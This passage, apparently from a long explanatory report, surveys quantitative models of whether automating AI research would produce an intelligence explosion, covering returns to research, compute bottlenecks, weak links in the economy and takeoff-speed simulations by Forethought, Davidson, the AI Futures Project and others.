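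The distance to the limit is even more speculative. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain uses perhaps 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. The gap is about four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. It then adds four to ten more because AI could learn more efficiently than people, for example through better data and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress.

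In the simulation, *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of software quality and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at the median of 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Progress therefore stops accelerating after less than two years' worth of improvement, although it may stay much faster than today for some time.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. It also tested two variants. One accounts for the time needed to retrain AI systems by using some of each software improvement to shorten training runs as progress gets faster. The other replaces the sudden speed-up at full automation with one that builds up over five years.

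| Version | At least 3 years of progress in one year | At least 10 years in one year | At least 3 years in four months | At least 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
| Retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| Gradual speed-up | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

Forethought rounds the main results to a probability of about 60% for three years of progress in one year and about 20% for ten years of progress in one year. The retraining variant hardly changes them. The gradual variant is harder to interpret because its inputs also changed. It begins with less advanced software, so Forethought raised the median *r* to 1.7 and the median distance to the limit to 14 years. Davidson later explained that the new inputs made this version faster and that a gradual speed-up with the original inputs would make takeoff slower.

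### How much of the result comes from the initial speed-up

The headline results depend much less on the feedback loop than one might expect. Software accounts for half of recent progress in the simulation, so three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress. If *r* is exactly 1 and there is no limit, an initial speed-up of six is enough to fit those six years into one. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year requires a speed-up of 20.

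Forethought used a log-uniform distribution for the speed-up, which makes a value between 2 and 4 as likely as one between 16 and 32. Under this distribution, the chance of a speed-up above 6 is 60%, and above 20 it is 17%. These figures assume no acceleration, yet they are almost the same as the simulation's 57% and 18%. High and low values of *r* apparently offset each other in the full simulation.

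Acceleration matters more over four months than over a year. At a constant pace, three years of progress in four months would need a speed-up of 18, which has a probability of 21%, but the simulation produces that much progress in 41% of cases. Ten years of progress in four months would need a constant speed-up of 60, which is outside the range, but it happens in 12% of simulated cases. A prediction of a rapid burst within a few months depends on the feedback loop, while a prediction of one very fast year depends mainly on how much automation helps at the start.

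The same calculation gives the initial speed-up needed for other values of *r*. The table keeps the exponent on research labour at 0.3 and leaves out the limit.

| Constant value of r | Speed-up needed for three years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 4 |
| 2.4 | 2 |

If *r* is 0.9, the median speed-up is just enough for the compression claim to hold, but if *r* is 0.6, even the highest speed-up that Forethought considers is too small. The compression claim can therefore be true while the acceleration claim is false, but only if *r* is not far below 1.

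### Precise outputs and uncertain inputs

In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the simulation was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. Forethought estimates that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits would hardly rule these out, and warned that people who saw a formal model with probabilities might mistake what were mostly guesses for evidence about the size of an intelligence explosion.

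Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions down precisely lets others see what follows from them and substitute their own. He agreed that the estimate for improvements beyond the brain was especially ungrounded and that the true uncertainty about the limit was wider than the simulation allowed. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts and added warnings about the guesswork.

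As Davidson says, the simulation is useful for showing which guesses matter. After another reader noticed that the upper estimates had been added up wrongly, Davidson tried a limit up to six orders of magnitude further away. The probability of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the probability of at least ten years rose by about ten percentage points from roughly 15%.

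The model's probabilities also depend on the range assumed for *r*. Forethought reports a chance of about 60% that progress will accelerate after the initial speed-up. That figure is the share of its assumed range, 0.4 to 3.6, that lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. If Forethought had chosen a range from 0.2 to 1.8, whose upper end is also nine times its lower end, the chance would have been 27%. Running the simulation more times would not provide better evidence for either figure.

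### Whether fast growth can last

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions for which nobody has given enough evidence. He criticises the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Since few things grow like this for long, he thinks the claim starts out improbable and needs unusually strong support.

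One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of research on them fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to put in far more labour and capital.

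The growth equation already includes this effect in β, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself show that *r* is below 1. Thorstad's own example of chips suggests that additional labour can sometimes outweigh the effect. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort increased 18-fold, or about four doublings. The returns were therefore around 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though research productivity fell sharply. The comparison with software is imperfect because this effort includes equipment as well as labour, and the figure for labour alone would be lower.

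Thorstad's other main argument is harder to answer. Even if AI is accelerating at some point, defenders of the singularity hypothesis also have to show that it will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that population would become infinite by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

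Estimates of *r* do not address this problem, because they describe the returns to past research, not how long those returns will last. GovAI accepts that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how far away these limits are. In its worked example, *r* has to stay at 1.39 while software becomes about 370 times better. Forethought notes that the largest well-documented gain in training efficiency for language models is about a hundredfold, over three years. The example requires returns to last somewhat longer than anyone has observed, and the version with λ = 0.6 requires them to last for 10,000 times as much improvement.

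The estimates provide some of the evidence that Thorstad found missing. They make it reasonable to take seriously the possibility that progress would accelerate for a while after full automation. They are much weaker evidence for the orders-of-magnitude leap beyond human intelligence that he criticises, because that leap depends on how far away the limit is.

### The five claims when the numbers change

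The acceleration claim lacks parameter robustness. It holds only if *r* is greater than 1, and 1 lies inside two of Ho and Whitfill's three credible intervals and near the middle of Forethought's range. Current evidence makes values above 1 somewhat more likely than values below, but using a different measure of research labour is enough to reverse the result.

The singularity claim fails at the same point. Even above that point, it holds only if *r* stays above 1 forever, which Forethought's limit rules out.

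The compression claim holds for a wider range of numbers, because a large initial speed-up can make up for an *r* slightly below 1. It still fails if automation makes software progress only two or three times faster and *r* is close to 1. Without a limit, it would hold for any *r* above 1, since the last year before the singularity contains infinitely many doublings. This is not good evidence for compression, because if λ exceeds β by only 0.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 54 years away, and progress does not triple in speed until software is about 10^47 times better.

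The basic equation begins at full automation and covers only AI research, so it does not test the early speed-up claim or the economy claim. Forethought's gradual variant does not test the early speed-up claim either, because it takes a gradual speed-up as an input.

For all values of λ and β, if research labour grows in proportion to software quality and *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. This conditional has the form of a robust theorem, but so far it is robust only to changes in the parameter values. It could still fail if research needs something that better software cannot supply.

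## Adding limited compute, hard-to-automate tasks and the wider economy

AI researchers need compute as well as labour, because they test ideas by training models. The basic equation leaves out compute, so extra research labour has the same effect however few experiments the researchers can run. This omission is serious for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen on roughly fixed hardware.

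### How labour and compute combine

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research done as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which this ratio rises. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Researchers who are short of compute could, for example, design their experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other.

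Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add this to the growth equation by replacing research labour, *E*, with research effort, *F*, which combines labour with research compute, *C*. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of software quality becomes

(1/A) dA/dt = F^λ / A^β

where

F = [γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula for effort turns into F = C^γ E^(1−γ).

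The table shows how much research effort increases if labour grows but compute does not. It gives compute two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI.

| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 5.9 | 10 | 126 |
| Infinity | 1.50 | 38 | infinity | infinity |

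If σ is 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers raises research effort only 1.5-fold, and adding even more researchers without more hardware raises it no further. If σ is 2, the same thousandfold increase raises research effort 126-fold.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions under which software quality would reach infinity in finite time with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, *r* has to exceed 1, as in the basic model. If σ equals 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of labour, so the threshold is 3 in this example. Under this assumption, Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* would have to be divided by three. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so software can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off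 an explosion without help from AI.

Progress accelerates at any given moment if *r* multiplied by labour's current share of the total inside the square brackets is greater than 1. That share starts at a third. If full automation multiplies research labour by 900, as in Forethought's simulation, the share rises to 94% when σ is 2 and falls to 0.06% when σ is 0.5. With GovAI's value of 1.39 for *r*, the product is then 1.3 when σ is 2 and almost zero when σ is 0.5. Even when σ is 2, research labour has to increase about 26-fold before the product passes 1. If automation brought a smaller increase, progress would slow at first and accelerate only after better software had made up the rest of the 26-fold increase.

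The compression claim is also weaker when σ is below 1. At a constant pace, it needs software progress to speed up roughly sixfold. If σ is 0.5, research effort cannot even double. If σ is 0.9, multiplying labour by 900 raises effort 5.8-fold, just short of the sixfold needed, and progress slows from there.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate comes from comparing these two changes.

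In the baseline version, which measures research compute directly, σ is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. The other version assumes that researchers learn from experiments close in scale to the company's largest models. Instead of compute, it uses the number of such experiments the company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This version estimates σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

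In an invented example, the same behaviour gives different values of σ depending on whether the input is measured as compute or as useful experiments. Suppose that wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. The relative price has changed by a factor of 10 and the ratio of compute to labour by a factor of 10², so σ is 2. Now suppose that the company's training runs have also become 100 times as large and that useful experiments have to grow with them. Each useful experiment then costs ten times as much as before, but the company still runs the same number per employee, so σ is 0.

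Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They have better data for the baseline, but accounting for the size of training runs changes the estimate drastically, which should not happen if raw compute were the right measure.

Both estimates also rely on limited data about research compute. The companies do not publish how much they use, so Whitfill and Wu used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

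The baseline estimate of 2.58 is sensitive to the choice of data and to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate fell to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, too imprecise to rule out values below 1. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

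### Getting more from the same hardware

People who expect a software explosion can reply that researchers don't need full-scale experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu include this in their frontier version and find that a fixed gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once, after which hardware limits progress again. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolation as their software improved. Extrapolation is also less reliable for techniques that work best at large scale, such as the transformer.

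Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training run needs half the compute, a company can do twice as many. But Whitfill and Wu note that an algorithmic advance improves frontier training runs by the same proportion. If useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the company can run no more of them than before. These savings would help if researchers could keep learning from models of a fixed level of ability, because each new algorithm would then let them train more such models on the same hardware.

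So the evidence doesn't settle whether limited compute would stop a software explosion. This depends more on whether discoveries made with small or old models also work on the best ones than on how many researchers AI can replace.

### Weak links

Full automation of AI research removes people from AI research by definition, but people may still be essential for some tasks in the chip factories that supply it and in the rest of the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links because they limit what the whole process can produce. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times as productive, partly because somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer inverts it almost instantly.

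Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model in which output requires many tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. Every task is then essential. If AI does some of them infinitely well and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of the economy that these tasks account for and σ is now the elasticity between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely productive software adds less than 1% to output. Infinitely productive AI in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, adds less than a fifth. The gains are much larger if tasks can replace one another more easily. With σ at 0.75, automating cognitive work multiplies output by 3.4, not far from the fourfold increase in Davidson's growth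 model.

These calculations describe a single change, but over time companies automate more tasks, and the extra output funds research that improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti simulated this process under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve relative to workers.

| Machines' yearly improvement relative to workers | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 percentage points | US private business since 1950 | Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the earlier trend |
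| 9.5 percentage points | The computer industry | Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 |

The last result holds only if machines eventually do every essential task. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth falls back in the long run to the rate at which people get better at them. Yet with the slower rate of improvement, the paths with and without such permanent weak links are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so people in that economy could not tell from growth statistics during that time whether an explosion lay ahead.

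The numbers are preliminary and depend on an uncertain measurement of how many tasks companies automated in the past. Jones and Tonetti got this measurement using ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and they call it "heroic". Halving the measured automation rate lowers their estimate of the machines' minimum advantage in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

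Critics also question whether the past is a good guide to the rate of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that AI will automate tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

### Feedback between fields of research

Jones and Tonetti model automation across the whole economy as a single process. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, instead divides research into sectors. Automation or a discovery in one sector makes research in others more productive, so a sector whose own returns are too low to sustain acceleration can still contribute to it. The paper calls these links between sectors the technological feedback loop.

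Suppose that *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.6 for chip design. Neither would accelerate alone. But better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers that a company can run, and the two gains multiply. If research labour doubles in both fields, software quality rises by a factor of 2^0.7 and chip quality by 2^0.6, so the company can run 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as many researchers. The values of *r* therefore add up, and their total of 1.3 is above the threshold.

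Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) applies this rule to three loops. In the software loop, AI writes better software for AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them.

| Loop | Why returns might be high enough | Probability of sustaining acceleration alone |
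|---|---|---|
| Software | *r* is about 1.2, with a wide range on both sides of 1 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | *r* has been about 5 in the past, and remains well above 1 after adjustments | About 65% |
| Chip production | Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to this | About 80% |

Forethought puts the probability at about 75% for the first two loops together and about 90% for all three. It describes the note as rough, and the percentages are judgements that leave aside regulation and other efforts to slow AI down. The loops could also fail together. For instance, all three will be weaker than expected if extra intelligence turns out to help research only a little.

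The chip loops matter most if Whitfill and Wu's frontier estimate is right. When labour and experiments are strict complements, research can grow only as fast as its compute, and the chip loops increase that compute. A σ below 1 therefore rules out a lasting explosion in software alone, but not one that includes chips. An explosion that includes chips would be slower, because hardware takes longer to replace than software.

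### Output that pays for research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances more research. The mathematics is easiest to follow with a single research sector, a case set out by Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models that they revised in 2025. Here *A* stands for technology in general, *Y* for output and *K* for capital, which includes the machines that do research:

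Y ∝ AK^α

(1/A) dA/dt ∝ K^λ / A^β

The exponent α describes how much output depends on capital. If people invest a constant share of output, capital ends up growing in proportion to output. Replacing *Y* with *K* in the first equation gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)), because more capital raises output, which pays for still more capital. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to

A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

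and it keeps rising if λ/(1−α) is greater than β. In terms of returns to research effort, *r*/(1−α) has to exceed 1. If α is a third, the economic loop multiplies *r* by 1.5, so any value above two thirds is enough.

Estimates of *r* for research in the economy as a whole are lower than those for software. Trammell and Korinek cite one of about a third. Another is about three fifths, after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. When α is a third, the economic loop multiplies these estimates by 1.5, giving 0.5 and 0.9, both too low for an explosion. But α rises as machines take over more of production. If it reached two thirds, the loop would triple *r*, and even the lower estimate would reach the threshold. Automation outside research can therefore determine whether the condition for an explosion is met, even if ideas remain just as hard to find.

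The general condition in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues has the same logic. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reached a singularity within six years with full automation of software research and only 5% automation of the other sectors.

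### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that this result holds despite bottlenecks from weak links, provided that task automation advances fast enough. Weak links seem to contradict the result because automating 5% of any process should hardly matter while people do the other 95%.

A task model in Trammell and Korinek's review shows why the speed of automation is so important. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it move to the tasks that remain and get more of those done. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work leaves out this movement. If machines are plentiful and people still do a share *u* of tasks, output is proportional to

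u^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, output grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time the share of tasks still done by humans halves. The weak links still limit production, but there are fewer of them and more people work on each.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Yearly growth in output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 170% |

Growth is exponential if companies automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and it accelerates if that fraction rises. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, the share of tasks that people do in US private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, which means companies automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. That rate is close to the one in the top row, and the formula gives growth of about 2.5% a year, roughly what the US economy achieved.

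Much of the apparent conflict between the two models therefore comes from different assumptions about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti start from the past pace of automation and let it increase gradually. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ask what would follow if AI made it much faster. In both models, growth can explode if the obstacles disappear quickly enough, but neither model can establish how quickly AI will remove them. But if people had to do some essential task forever, *u* could never reach zero, and output would eventually stop accelerating however quickly other tasks were automated.

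### Automating production or only research

Trammell and Korinek's review describes as robust the finding that economic growth will rise dramatically if machines can do all the work of producing goods, even without automated research. At present, extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them. Once machines can build and operate other machines, they can multiply without extra people. If every robot can build half a robot a year, the number of robots grows by 50% annually, even with no improvement in technology. If robots also become better at building robots, growth accelerates.

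The finding holds whether machines are perfect or merely good substitutes for workers, and it doesn't depend on a particular assumption about how much people save. Limited natural resources weaken the finding but don't overturn it. If land and other resources in fixed supply account for a constant 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, automating production raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. Growth doesn't keep accelerating unless technological progress also speeds up, so the economy would be transformed within a decade but still fail the test for the economy claim. If some resource were truly irreplaceable, it would eventually cap output.

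Automating research while people still do the production work has a less certain effect. With *r* at a third, long-run growth in technology rises from a third to a half of the population growth rate, which is too small a rise to count as explosive growth. Growth would boom temporarily, since the number of researchers could increase very quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI used computing as efficiently as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity had been doubling every ten months.

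Several things could prevent the boom from becoming an explosion even if *r* is higher in AI research than elsewhere:

- Some experiments have to happen one after another, so adding researchers may speed up progress only to a certain point.
- Researchers may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as what people learn on the job. More virtual researchers would not produce more of it.
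- A company develops a new product in the hope of earning profits until something better replaces it. If innovations arrive too quickly, the profits do not last long enough to justify the investment.

The opposite is also possible. Returns to research have been high in software and chips, and AI research may duplicate less effort than human research, because one large system can coordinate work that separate people cannot. Trammell and Korinek also point out that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate production, so research might not remain the only automated part of the economy for long.

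### The five claims with more mechanisms

| Claim | Condition for it to hold | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | *r* is above 1 and research labour can replace compute, or chip technology and production join the feedback loop | Fixed hardware, if labour and compute are complements |
| Compression | Automation makes software progress roughly six times as fast before bottlenecks take hold | A shortage of experiments that limits the initial speed-up |
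| Singularity | The conditions for acceleration hold indefinitely | Any essential input that stops growing |
| Early speed-up | AI removes enough bottlenecks in research while people still do part of it | Weak links that delay most of the gain until the last tasks |
| Economy | Machines take over production as well as research, and technology keeps improving faster | Essential tasks that only people can do, or irreplaceable resources |

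None of the claims is structurally robust without conditions. The acceleration claim comes closest, because it can hold even when compute is scarce if the chip feedback loops are strong. Strong chip feedback loops do little to support the compression claim, because a new chip factory takes more than a year to build.

The economy claim has the clearest support of the five if its condition is met, but that condition is hard to meet, and automating AI research is not enough. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones's argument is compatible with very rapid growth in AI capabilities.

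Doublings of software quality eventually take less and less time if research labour grows in proportion to software quality, *r* is above 1, and labour can substitute for every input that stays fixed. The last condition is an addition to the basic model, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether AI research meets it.

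## Modelling the years before AI research is fully automated

The basic equation starts at full automation, but how much warning people get depends on what happens before then. If partly automated research already makes progress much faster, governments and safety researchers will see takeoff coming. If most of the speedup comes only when the last few tasks are automated, they may get little warning before takeoff begins. Several models simulate this period by having AI take over research step by step.

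### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built an early model of this kind, the Full Takeoff Model, for his 2023 report to Open Philanthropy. It tracks the effective compute used in the largest AI training run:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, modest growth in each can produce rapid growth in effective compute. If software improves by 30% in a year, computing per dollar by 25% and spending by 20%, effective compute almost doubles.

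The model links effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms would be enough for 20% of tasks, and 10^36 operations would be enough for all of them. AI automates the tasks that need the least effective compute first. Each newly automated task speeds up research on software and chips and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs, so AI can perform the next tasks sooner.

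Davidson's estimate of the time from 20% to full automation changed considerably as he added detail.

| Version of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation with human investment only | 8 years |
| More careful treatment of human investment, including bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also automates research and production | 5 years |
| Uncertain inputs, which rule out a large gap if full automation needs little compute | 4 years |
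| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The first row is distance divided by speed. The distance from 10^32 to 10^36 is four orders of magnitude, and human investment alone covers about half an order of magnitude a year. Feedback from automation then shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

With Davidson's input ranges, the median takeoff in the full simulation lasts 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. These figures exclude runs that do not reach full automation by 2100. When takeoff is measured only on tasks in software and hardware research, it often starts earlier and its median length is 4.3 years.

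The size of the gap is probably the most important input. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. If the gap were two orders of magnitude, companies could cross it in two or three years without help from AI, because using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run would cover half of it. A small gap like this explains many of the simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year.

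In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer considered much of Davidson's evidence for the gap irrelevant, such as how much extra computing takes an AI from weak to strong play within a single game. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest useful task is for AI than the easiest, and AI had already passed the best humans in some fields before it could do anything useful in others. The reviewer also pointed out that several of the estimates were lower limits, so Davidson should have used the highest of them instead of something near their average, which would make takeoff slower.

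Other objections concerned the equations. The model multiplied software by hardware, which assumes that a better algorithm gives the same percentage gain at every scale. This is not true of the transformer, and the reviewer calculated that extrapolating from runs of 10^24 operations to 10^36 would understate its value by a factor of about 150. The model also left out the option of automating tasks earlier by letting a less thoroughly trained AI compute for longer on each task, although the results were very sensitive to this option.

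The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still thought it was close to the best this kind of analysis could do. The reviewer advised presenting the conclusions as those of the model given certain parameter values. Davidson's sensitivity analysis varied one input at a time and held the others at their defaults, which can mislead if the effect of one input depends on another. The reviewer therefore asked for each input's average effect over many settings of the others, and for tests of inputs in pairs.

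Later events support that advice. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks) around 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he assumed, and with updated inputs the same equations give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations may still be sound, but fitting them to new data does not test them.

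### Coding, research taste and experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the long list of tasks with two skills, coding and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model estimates its date by extrapolating METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in compute and for AI's own contribution to research.
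2. AI acquires research taste. When its taste matches that of the best human researcher, AI research is fully automated.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and, eventually, the limits of intelligence. The project defines superintelligence as a lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, twice as large as the lead of the best humans over the median professional.

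Research effort in the model is research taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. Automated coding raises the number of experiments, but its benefits shrink as the company runs short of compute. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep raising research effort when compute is scarce. The company's overall taste is the average across its human and AI researchers. It rises slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI does most of the work.

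After full automation, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. With the inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the developers, one occurred in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79 in the basic model. Takeoff can continue in that case because compute keeps growing.

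The resulting forecasts are widely spread. Lifland's simulations gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the project's estimate for a slightly less demanding endpoint, AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is 1.5 years at full speed. This estimate cannot be compared directly with Davidson's 2.9 years, because the two start and end at different milestones.

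Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, said he trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of full coding automation. He expected that disputes about how to model takeoff would matter more than new evidence about the parameters.

The project's previous model, published in April 2025 with the scenario *AI 2027*, used a similar milestone called the superhuman coder and put it at January 2027 with median inputs. The new model put it at December 2031. About two years of this roughly five-year difference came from giving partly automated research a smaller effect. In the old model, a permanent doubling of research effort permanently doubled the pace of progress, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A bug also exaggerated the speed-up from AI systems that came before the milestone.

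A much simpler model also predicts large gains from gradual automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. The model has no separate stage for full coding automation or superhuman taste, so the prediction of very large gains does not depend on the AI Futures Project's three stages.

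### How much half automation speeds up research

The Full Takeoff Model treats tasks much like the task model in Trammell and Korinek's review. Automating half of the tasks at least doubles the amount of work done, and the gain is larger if AI does far more of the automated work than people did. The cap on this gain depends on σ, which here is the elasticity between tasks. Davidson's best guess is equivalent to a σ of two thirds, which caps the gain at eightfold, while Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 caps it at 2.7-fold.

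These figures describe cognitive work. In Davidson's model, software research also depends on compute for experiments, which lowers the gain. The last column below shows the effect if compute has two thirds of the weight and the elasticity between labour and compute is 1, as in one of the earlier examples.

| Half of research tasks automated | Cognitive work multiplied by | Research effort multiplied by |
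|---|---|---|
| AI matches what people produced | 2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited AI labour, σ = 2/3 | 8 | 2 |

The early speed-up claim requires the pace to at least double while people still do part of the research. Without the limit on compute, automating half of the research is enough in every row. With the limit, that is enough only under the most generous assumption. At three-quarters automation, the same calculation gives between 1.6 and 4 times the research effort, so the speed-up could still come before full automation, but with less time between the two.

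The AI Futures Project gives no figure for half automation, but it describes how its two models differ halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. In the old model, AI at that point has half of its eventual effect on a logarithmic scale, so if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. The new model gives a smaller speed-up at the halfway point, so it is probably closer to the last column of the table than to the middle one.

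A one-off increase in research effort also speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, software has been improving at a steady rate, and automation suddenly doubles research effort. Progress is twice as fast at first. By the time software would have doubled at the old pace, progress is only 33% faster than before the increase, and after another such period it is 14% faster. AI therefore has to keep taking over more of the work, or doing it better, to keep progress at twice its former speed.

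### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback must be before AI alone can accelerate AI progress, with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it does not require full automation. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

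- the returns to research effort, *r*;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

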